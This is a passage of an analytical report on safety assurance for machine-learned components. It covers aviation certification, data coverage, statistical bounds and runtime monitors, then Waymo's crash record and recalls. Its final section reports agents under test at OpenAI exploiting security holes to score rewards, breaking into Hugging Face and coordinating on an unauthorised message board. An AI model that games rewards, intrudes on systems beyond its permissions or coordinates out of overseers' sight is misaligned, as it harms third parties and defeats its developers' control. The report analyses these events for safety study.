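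Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from system requirements to code and back up through the tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, so the drawing becomes a W. Take a camera system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. The steps are roughly these:

1. Safety engineers work out what could happen if the system fails and set its assurance level, as they would for any other equipment.
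2. Engineers write requirements for the "machine learning constituent", which is the network together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. They also describe the conditions in which it has to work.
3. They collect and label images that match this description, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
4. They choose a type of network, train it and compare versions on the validation set.
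5. They measure the chosen version's performance on the test set. If it falls short, they go back to the data, the training or the requirements.
6. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer. Programmers write the code that runs it under DO-178C, and hardware engineers follow DO-254, the equivalent standard for electronics.
7. They check that the converted network still behaves like the trained one.
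8. They test the constituent against its requirements, and then the complete system.

The network does not learn in service. EASA told a Halldale aviation training magazine, for the article *Navigating the Runway*, that it expects the manufacturer to treat any retraining as a controlled and documented change.

### The operational design domain and its data

The operational design domain is the description of conditions in step 2. The *Runway Sign Classifier* project, a research system from the Technical University of Munich and NASA Ames, turned its description into requirements for the images:

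| Condition | Categories the images must include |
|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
| Distance from the sign | 10–12, 12–14 and 14–16 metres |
| Height above the ground | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6 and 1.6–1.9 metres |
| Sideways distance from the sign's centre line | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4 and 1.4–2 metres |

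The images came from flight simulators. The researchers tagged each one with its categories, and a program linked the tags to the written requirements in both directions. A reviewer could look up which images were linked to the fog requirement, or find images linked to no requirement. This is close to the "domain coverage model" that Aravantinos and Diehl had proposed, and it restores part of traceability.

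However, four images could cover every category, because no condition has more than four categories. The table allows 1,296 combinations, and a dataset could meet the requirements as written without including any images of fog at dusk. *Runway Sign Classifier* used a histogram to see how many images fell in each category. This would reveal that a dataset had only four images, but not that a combination was missing.

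The links also can't show whether the categories are right. A later study of a similar system assumes that a pilot takes 3 seconds to react and that the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. On those figures, a pilot who gets the warning 16 metres from the sign can stop in time only below about 9 knots. Automatic braking, with no reaction time, would raise the limit to about 27 knots. Whoever writes the requirements has to notice this, just as someone had to think of a flooded runway for the A320.

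The study, Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), adds that developers need to know how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are possible. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of signs in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. If 5 per cent of its images are foggy, it misses about 2 per cent of signs overall. At an airport where 30 per cent are foggy, the same detector misses nearly 7 per cent.

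In its guidance, EASA asks developers to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and to check their data against those definitions. It also asks for the training, validation and test sets to be independent. If developers randomly divide the video frames from one taxi run among the sets, nearly identical images end up in both training and test data, and the network can score well by recognising what it has in effect already seen. Splitting the data by flight or by airport avoids this.

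EASA's June 2026 concept paper calls the operational domain a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the paper's opening chapters. A developer who cannot trace an output to a rule shows instead that the output occurred within the declared conditions. This is a much weaker link, because the network can still be wrong in conditions where it is supposed to work.

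### How many images fix an error rate

One of EASA's objectives asks for quantifiable generalization bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network could do in service than in development. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory. If developers test a network on N independent samples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most

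2 exp(−2Nε²)

Calling the acceptable chance δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To estimate the network's error rate to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, ε and δ are both set to 0.01. The number of samples required is the natural logarithm of 200, about 5.3, divided by 0.0002, which is about 26,500. If the network gets 2 per cent of them wrong, its true error rate is very probably between 1 and 3 per cent.

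That number is for one network that the developers chose before looking at the test results. If they instead compare 100 networks on the same test set and keep the best, which Cima and colleagues warned against, the usual correction replaces 2/δ with 200/δ and raises the number of samples to about 49,500.

The same correction shows why developers can't use the error on the training data. Training in effect picks one network from all those its weights could represent. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so this form of the bound would need about 111 billion training images. Mathematicians have tighter bounds, but a separate test set avoids the problem. EASA managed a two-year project, MLEAP, that looked for practical ways to meet this and other objectives.

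#### Frames that fail together

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 26,500 of them in under 15 minutes. They are nowhere near 26,500 independent samples, because if glare hides a sign in one frame, it will usually hide it in the next. Statisticians estimate the number of independent samples that a set of clips is worth as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames in each clip and ρ measures how closely the errors within a clip go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With 300 frames per clip and ρ at 0.5, the 26,500 frames are worth about 176 independent ones. They would fix the error rate only to within about 12 percentage points.

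Pai's sign detector shows how the same mistake can undermine a safety calculation. The failure of its alert would be a minor condition, which may happen once in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree gives the network and its processing a share of that, and since an average flight passes two signs, the system may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. No network is that good on a single image, so the system looks at 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if it appears in at least 6. It misses the sign if 7 or more images fail. If p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and the images fail independently, the chance of missing it altogether is

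Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. At p = 0.124 this comes to the permitted 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 1 in 20,000 and leaves some margin. Half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1 then serves as the tolerance ε, with δ at 0.001, and Hoeffding's inequality asks for 26,393 independent samples.

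An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots takes the 12 images in just over a second. If anything that hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, the chance of missing the sign is 1 in 10, or 500 times the limit, even though the network meets its requirement for single images. The benefit of voting depends on independent failures, as it did in N-version programming.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, uses the formula only to set requirements, and says that developers must verify the system on real sequences. This is right, but it moves the difficulty to verification. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, developers would have to test it on about 23,000 whole encounters without a miss, which is 11,500 flights at two signs per flight.

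#### The distance from aviation's targets

This calculation is for a minor failure. The limit for a major failure, the worst that DAL C covers, is 1 in 100,000 per hour, and a test with a tolerance of 1 in 100 gives almost no evidence about whether a component meets it. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of ten multiplies the number of samples needed by a hundred, so a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 takes 26.5 billion samples. Even then, the test measures errors per image, while the limit is set in failures per hour.

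Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any error rate. For a detector that misses about 10 per cent of images, a standard approximation requires about 6,000 samples, compared with 26,500 under Hoeffding's inequality. If the network makes no errors in the test, 460,000 samples are enough to show an error rate below 1 in 100,000. But showing that it meets the catastrophic limit would take 4.6 billion hours of error-free testing, as it would for conventional software, and someone would also have to label the images.

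### The network on board

Developers usually train a network on large computers and then convert it for a much smaller one on the aircraft. They may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can change the network's answers. The single-neuron landing detector had weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a constant of −2.5, and reported a landing if the total was above zero. A conversion program that keeps only whole numbers must round −2.5 to −2 or −3. The detector still gives all the right answers with −2, but with −3 an aircraft standing still on the runway scores 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the detector wrongly reports that the aircraft has not landed.

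EASA's guidance therefore requires developers to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. If they change the onboard computer, they must work out which evidence to produce again. Developers usually check a conversion by running the trained and converted networks on the same inputs and comparing the results. This check is one of the strongest parts of learning assurance because the trained network provides the expected output for every test, so nobody has to label the inputs, but it does not show that the trained network's outputs were correct.

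### Two networks and a monitor

The first version of the *Runway Sign Classifier* only showed pilots which signs it had detected, and the researchers argued that it met DO-178C at DAL D. The second could trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, so it had to meet DAL C, which adds objectives for low-level requirements. To meet DAL C, the researchers ran two networks side by side. Different people built the two networks, using different programming languages and network designs, and images from different flight simulators. A hand-written monitor compared the outputs and suppressed them if the networks identified different signs or placed the sign in different parts of the image.

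In the researchers' analysis of 23 DO-178C and related objectives that apply at DAL C but not at DAL D, the project met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the networks instead of the final code, and justified the other 5 by the architecture. Those 5 include reporting derived requirements, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, covering low-level requirements with tests, and statement coverage. The project could not meet them directly because a network's weights are unreadable. The second network compensates for these unmet objectives but does not meet them, and each network on its own is still a DAL D component.

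The argument depends on the two networks failing independently, and *Runway Sign Classifier* doesn't report how often both are wrong together. Using two simulators helps, but if neither reproduces a dirty lens or low sun on a wet sign, neither network will have been trained on those conditions. Regulators may also object. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doesn't reduce the assurance level just because a learned component is part of a larger system, so a developer would have to show why two dissimilar networks and a monitor justify a reduction.

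#### What a monitor costs

The monitor measures agreement by drawing a box around the sign for each network and dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. It accepts any result above 0.32. This is a loose standard, because two boxes of equal size pass if they share just under half of their area. The researchers chose it to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time on their test images. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but blank the display more often. The researchers gave no figure for the dangerous errors that a threshold of 0.32 would let through.

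Other monitors check whether an input belongs to the operational design domain. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 would cause a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of those but rejects 5 per cent of harmless images. It will reject about 500 harmless images for every dangerous one it catches. A crew whose warning system drops out that often may stop relying on it or switch it off.

Losing the function is acceptable when something else can take over. A pilot can read the sign through the window, so the classifier can safely stop giving an answer. An aircraft that taxis itself with nobody on board needs a second way to find signs, or at least a way to stop. ASTM F3269, an American standard for this approach, describes systems that pair a complex function with a monitor and a simpler backup that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. For many vision tasks, nobody knows how to write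 such a backup.

### What replaces each missing link

Learning assurance rebuilds some of the old links, replaces others with measurements and leaves a few without any substitute:

| Evidence for conventional software | Nearest equivalent for a learned component | How much it restores |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements trace to high-level ones | Requirements for the constituent, with its operational design domain | All of it |
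| High-level requirements trace to low-level ones | Written data requirements trace to individual images | The link as far as the data |
| Developers report derived requirements | None | Nothing |
| Low-level requirements trace to code | Comparison of the trained and onboard networks | Most of it |
| Every requirements-based test passes | Error rate on independent test data, with a bound | A statistic in place of a pass |
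| Structural coverage exposes unrequested functions | Tests with noise and unusual inputs, and coverage of the domain | A sample in place of a check |
| Version records identify the code | Records of the data, training settings and versions | All of it |

The records in the last row let an investigator find out exactly which images and settings produced a network. But even a developer with perfect records may not know why the network behaved in a particular way, such as missing a sign.

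*Runway Sign Classifier* found no objective in EASA's 2023 guidance to match DO-178C's treatment of derived requirements, nor any for tracing low-level requirements or covering them with tests. The gap in derived requirements is the most serious, because DO-178C uses them to bring unexpected behaviour to the attention of safety engineers. A statistic such as an overall error rate can't fill this gap, because the errors behind a rate of 1 per cent could be scattered over harmless cases or concentrated in one kind of sign at one airport.

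### Drafts from Europe and the joint committee

EUROCAE and SAE International, whose joint group wrote the 2021 statement of concerns, have been working on a standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, to go with DO-178C. Their committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it for anything above DAL C, so it would not cover the invented landing detector, which is two levels higher, at Level A.

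It has not been published. An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the web page of EUROCAE's working group WG-114 still listed a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on worked examples and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

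The slides say that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On its own, this repeats the confusion of reliability with safety that Leveson and others criticised, since a network can score well and still fail in exactly the cases that kill people. But the draft keeps the ordinary hazard assessment, so developers have to consider the consequences of errors when they set thresholds. The slides also say that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This fits the view that learned faults are systematic. It is hard to reconcile with accepting a known share of wrong answers, unless "correct" means only that the model reached its threshold.

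EASA is writing binding rules at the same time. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves EASA to work them into aviation law. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them under their supervision, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It bars systems from learning in service and at first limits how critical a learned component may be. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply these general rules to aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. In a summary of its AI work for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) did not mention having issued the second proposal, and conceded that requirements may not fully describe how a data-driven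 system behaves.

On 3 June 2026 the agency also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which is guidance and not law, and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft guidance adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts), and automation with a remote human or none at all. The draft rules, however, don't yet allow a learned component in the most critical functions.

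According to mefby, the paper would also let a system that makes flying safer overall drop one assurance level, within limits and never for the most catastrophic failures. A good argument for this is that a warning system that catches half of all wrong turns is better than none. But a developer would have to show the benefit with accident or incident rates, which are hard to measure when the events are rare.

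### Process in Europe, the finished model in America

EASA started with general guidance and plans to approve products under it, while the FAA started with individual products. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA tells applicants to use the existing rules wherever they can and to settle anything new in an "issue paper", an agreement between the agency and one applicant on how to show compliance. Both agencies accept a trained network only if it no longer learns.

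They disagree more about ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main worry was that it would arrive too late to support the new European rules, while the FAA objected that it puts more weight on how developers build a network than on the network they end up with. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model and supply evidence on six points:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data;
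- what it does inside and outside its operational design domain;
- its expected error on new inputs;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much an output changes when an input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The experiments on underspecification support the FAA's position. D'Amour and colleagues used one process to train 50 versions of a classifier, and some classified pixelated pictures more accurately than others. An inspector who approved the process would have approved all 50. Inspectors can detect such differences only by testing the particular network that goes on the aircraft.

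Testing the finished model can also miss problems, because testers can only try what they think of. The FAA defines unintended behaviour as what a model does with inputs from outside its domain, so a strange response to an ordinary input would count only as part of the expected error. The language model that gave dangerous answers about fishing trips was responding to ordinary questions. Examining its training data for poisonous fish recipes would have been more likely to reveal the problem than testing the model at random.

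In practice the two agencies ask for much of the same evidence. EASA requires performance tests on independent data, and the FAA asks about training data. The disagreement still matters to manufacturers because they want one set of evidence that both agencies will accept, as they have with DO-178C.

#### The cruise-level adviser

The FAA's best-known case is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the best altitude but needs a lot of computation, so Collins trained a small neural network to do the same job. A bad recommendation wastes fuel or adds a little work, and the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function is at DAL D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed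 on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper.

Bezzecchi and two colleagues, including Darren Cofer, who works for Collins, call this a pathfinder that shows how new machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. The case does show that the FAA will accept a neural network as part of aircraft equipment, and it settled practical matters such as what the paperwork should contain.

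It does not test the hard case. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at DAL D, so the missing link is not a problem there. The older algorithm can also serve as the specification, as it can for networks that calculate an aircraft's dynamics. Comparing the algorithm with the learned component 4.6 million times, at a tenth of a second each, would take a little over five days. If the two never differed by more than an agreed amount, the test would show with 99 per cent confidence that larger differences occur less than once in a million inputs of that kind.

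No older algorithm reliably finds a pedestrian or a runway sign. The sign classifier is the better test of this difficulty, but it is a research project that uses simulated images, and no authority has had to decide whether to allow it on an aircraft. A DAL C network that interprets real images, with no second source of correct answers, would be a much more informative precedent than another advisory network.

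### Roads and industry

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO 26262 leaves out. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough for the situation, as when low sun dazzles a camera. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the system or restrict its use to address known hazards, and search for unknown ones with simulation and road tests. This approach suits learned components well, since they can usually miss a pedestrian without anything having broken, but the standard was not written mainly for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. It includes a lifecycle for data and calls for an argument that the remaining errors are acceptable.

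ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers the use of AI in safety-related systems across industry, which IEC 61508 hardly addressed. It sorts AI technology into three classes: some that existing safety standards can handle, some that need additional methods, and some for which no adequate methods are known. It is a technical report and sets no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can set them.

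Two other documents ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in April 2020. It lists at length what the argument has to consider but lets developers choose the methods and set the targets. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers a single learned component. Its six stages deal with the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. Under AMLAS, people who did not develop the model should hold the verification data. Bezzecchi and colleagues list both documents among the influences on ED-324.

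One advantage of a safety case over a list of objectives is that developers have to write down why the evidence is enough. A developer might claim that a car can tolerate a detector that misses a pedestrian in 1 frame out of 100, because the car captures dozens of frames as it approaches. The developer would then have to state the assumption that the misses are independent, and a reviewer could ask what happens if the pedestrian's coat causes the detector to miss them in every frame.

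## The argument over a new technical age, 2022 to 2026

The third age of safety focused on management and culture. It started from the belief, shared by Reason, that engineers already had most technical hazards under control. Learned components weaken that belief. If engineers can't explain why a network fails, or show that it won't, the technology itself may once again be the main safety problem.

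That claim combines three questions, which can have different answers:

1. Do incidents start in the behaviour of the learned component?
2. Do engineers lack a method for finding such faults before the component goes into use?
3. Would technical work on the component reduce harm more than anything else?

The overdoses at Tyler, for example, came from a fault in the Therac-25's software, but a simple hardware circuit would have prevented them even if nobody had found the fault.

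### Faults that retraining can move

No programmer writes a learned fault, so a reviewer has no decision to question. Nobody can point to the fault in the network's weights, and the experiments on training data suggest that reading the data is a poor substitute. Repair is also difficult, because engineers usually correct a network by adding examples and retraining it, which can change its answers to other inputs.

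A model with three weights is enough to show this. Its score for an input x is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Suppose the score for input A = (1, 1, 0) is too low by 1. A training step adds some multiple of A to the weights, and adding half of A corrects the score exactly. But the score for another input, B = (0, 1, 1), then changes by

½(A·B) = ½(1×0 + 1×1 + 0×1) = ½

If B's score was right before the repair, its error is now half of what A's was. Only inputs for which A·B is zero keep their old scores. In a large network, the gradients for the two inputs take the place of A and B, and an engineer can't assume that their dot product is zero.

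Engineers can keep B in the training set so that its score doesn't fall, but this protects only the examples they have collected. An improved overall score can also hide new errors. If retraining reduces a network's errors on 100,000 test images from 2,000 to 1,500, it may have fixed 900 errors and introduced 400 new ones. The engineers can list those 400, but they can't list the new errors on images outside the test set.

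Repairs to conventional software also introduce errors, but a programmer can usually work out which parts depend on the changed line and concentrate the tests there. A retrained network needs testing all over again. This is a good reason to think that safety engineering lacks methods it needs for machine learning. It doesn't establish how many accidents come from learned faults, or whether better networks would prevent more accidents than better safeguards would.

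### Hazards outside the model

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI. Dobbe's central argument is that technical choices about the model are not enough to make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people who use it, the organizations around them and the rules they work under. MCAS is a good example from conventional software, because it met its requirements and was still unsafe.

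One of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers can adjust the model to reduce bias in its predictions. But if the police who use it already make too many arrests in certain neighbourhoods, they will keep doing so, and their arrest records will become training data for the next version, which would bring the bias back.

Dobbe recommends that designers start from hazards, which Leveson defines as states the whole system should never be in, and then work out who or what will prevent each one. Any controller, human or machine, needs four things: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a sound model of the process. Dobbe finds all four missing or defective in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of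 fraud. Many of the families fell into heavy debt. Designers who had considered what a false accusation does to a family would have seen the need for a proper way to contest one. A more accurate classifier would have reduced the number of false accusations without giving the remaining innocent families any better protection.

Dobbe's other main example supports both sides. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. American investigators found that Tesla's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and that the car's system could not identify the crossing lorry. Dobbe says the company should either make the vision system able to detect such predictable situations or restrict it to situations where its errors can't create a hazard. The first remedy is technical work on the component, and the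 second requires knowing where the component makes errors, which engineers struggle to find out about a network. A systems approach can establish that the car must not hit a lorry, but it doesn't give designers a way to show that the network will recognise every lorry.

Dobbe's answer is to expect models to fail and focus on safeguards that work when a model fails. This is sound advice where a safe fallback exists, as it does for a radiotherapy machine. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) is another paper written from a system-safety view, in response to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

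Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that deployed AI systems often do not work at all, and that scholars and policymakers debate whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it works. Some developers build products haphazardly and promote them deceptively, and their customers use them for jobs they can't do. The trouble does start in the component in such cases, because the product is technically defective. But if an ordinary trial would have exposed the defect, the lack of a method is not to blame. Somebody sold or bought the product without checking it, so the remedy is up to companies, buyers and regulators. The paper relies on case studies, which show that such failures happen but not what share of AI incidents they make up.

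### A school bus in Austin

If the three ages overlap, as Reason and others thought, a new technical problem doesn't replace the older human and organizational ones. An incident in Texas involved all three kinds of problem. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that can ask a human in a remote office for advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

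On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. The car sent the remote office the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car stopped correctly but requested help with something its designers presumably wanted it to recognise by itself. A person in another state gave the wrong answer, and the company had set up its operation so that one wrong answer could set the car moving again. Better recognition might have made the request unnecessary, and so might a rule that the car stays stopped while it detects a stop arm. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, a reminder that this is still a common problem with human drivers. The board has not yet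 determined the probable cause.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars are the largest test so far of learned components in a job where mistakes can kill. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers:

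| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously hurt or killed | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Anybody hurt | 1,024 | 183 |
| Pedestrian hurt | 93 | 7 |

The 95 per cent reduction that Waymo reports comes from comparing 3 crashes with a human figure of 58. The count is small, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of up to about 8.8, which would still be 85 per cent below the human figure.

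The company did this analysis itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

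Road safety has an advantage over aviation because a fleet can be measured against human drivers. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles. By the formula that gave 4.6 billion hours for flight software, about 22 million miles without a serious crash would show with 99 per cent confidence that a fleet does better. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles in March, and in the spring Waymo's cars were covering 22 million miles roughly every six or seven weeks.

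But this measurement comes after the cars are carrying passengers, so it cannot find faults before use. It also combines results from many versions of the software, any of which may have had faults that the others lacked. It covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. According to analysts cited by Quartz, Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

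The record is strong evidence against one version of the new-technical-age claim. On these streets, cars with learned components do far less harm than human drivers, so the technology isn't the main source of injury. The record also suggests that technical work can greatly reduce harm by replacing tired, drunk or distracted drivers.

### What Waymo's repairs changed

Waymo nevertheless filed five safety recalls in the twelve months to November 2026. The company owns all the cars, so a recall usually means that it changes their software or limits where they drive:

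| Filed | What the cars did | What the repair changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | Clearing the way for other vehicles no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus |
| May 2026 | Slowed for deep floodwater on faster roads but did not stop | Weather controls and new maps keep cars away from such roads when the risk is high |
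| July 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones at speed | Cars recognise the zones better, give them more priority and slow down; staff handle planned closures better |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | No software repair yet; cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Cars respond better to officers directing traffic |

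The school-bus fault is the best documented. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, explains how it arose. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo produced a software release with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the older feature then moved the car on. Police or schools issued 12 citations over the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, but there were no collisions.

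Waymo changed the predictions that fed a sensible feature, and the combination was dangerous, although the company had apparently not written a rule for passing school buses. Leveson's approach describes accidents like this, which arise from how parts interact. The case also resembles the Therac-20's software fault, which did no harm until AECL built a machine without the old interlocks. Engineers usually build such prediction methods with machine learning, but the recall report doesn't specify whether this one was learned or whether Waymo repaired the fault by retraining, by changing a written rule, or both.

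In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations the regulator identified came after Waymo finished installing the new software. The original fault may have survived the repair, or a different one may produce the same behaviour. In the Austin incident, two months after the repair, a person gave a wrong answer, so at least one later violation had a cause that the December report does not describe. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing and news reports, NHTSA has not published its total, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is mildly encouraging, but school buses run much less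 in the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

The flood fault looks more like a mistake in setting priorities than a failure to detect the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit that detected floodwater it might not be able to cross, slowed, and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, or, in the terms of the aviation drafts, narrowed their operational design domain. Such a restriction works quickly and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, but it protects the cars only if the company can predict where the floods will be.

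#### Freeway closures

Waymo's freeway repairs show how hard it is to tell whether a fault has been fixed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zones or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The company stopped freeway trips, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

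*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide. The recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

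Waymo's chronology lists 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring, and there were 11 over 40 days in the autumn. These counts don't show that the June repair achieved almost nothing, because the fleet was growing, the spring list may be incomplete, and the number of freeway miles in each period is missing. The autumn incidents may also have had a different trigger. The clusters of incidents are more informative. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day, which engineers would expect of a systematic failure, because every car carries the same fault and meets similar conditions.

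The hand-signal recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

All five recalls concern what the cars did with no driver on board, so these incidents do mostly start in the behaviour of the automated system. That is a weaker finding than that a learned component was at fault. Only the July report mentions a failure to recognise something, and it lists this as one of two possible reasons. Waymo learned of the school-bus, flood and construction-zone faults from events on public roads, which suggests that its testing before release did not, and perhaps could not, find them.

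Waymo's repairs have taken two approaches to reducing harm. Waymo changed the software where it thought it understood the fault. For the floods and the latest freeway closures, it restricted the cars instead while its engineers looked for a lasting remedy. The crash statistics are little help in judging which approach reduces harm more, because most of these faults had hurt nobody and the statistical comparison doesn't cover the freeway faults.

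### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board.

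OpenAI's investigation found a possible origin in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards for succeeding. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program used a security hole to get at the original, copied the answer and earned full credit.

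Simple arithmetic shows how rewards can teach agents to cheat. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds once in 1,000 tries and an exploit succeeds once in 100. If agents try each method 100,000 times, training rewards 100 honest successes and 1,000 exploits, so ten out of eleven rewards go to exploits. If the tool needed for the honest method is broken, every reward goes to an exploit. Agents can learn to cheat this way without being instructed to, so a reviewer won't find the problem by reading their instructions.

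This is better evidence for a new technical age than anything in the Waymo recalls, because the developer itself links the misbehaviour to training. But other decisions contributed. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to use on it. People chose those tasks and decided how much time and computing power to allow. The agents also ran without the same kind of safeguards OpenAI uses for its public models. Warning signs had appeared weeks before, which makes the incident resemble the latent failures Reason described.

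OpenAI could not predict the attack by inspecting the model, but it had evidence from training that agents were learning to exploit their surroundings. Acting on that evidence would have addressed a technical fault by organizational means.

One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that security controls must be independent of one another, so that one can stop an agent when another fails. Independence is harder to achieve here than with relays, because an agent that has got past one control may use what it learned to get past the next.

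### Records too thin to assign a cause

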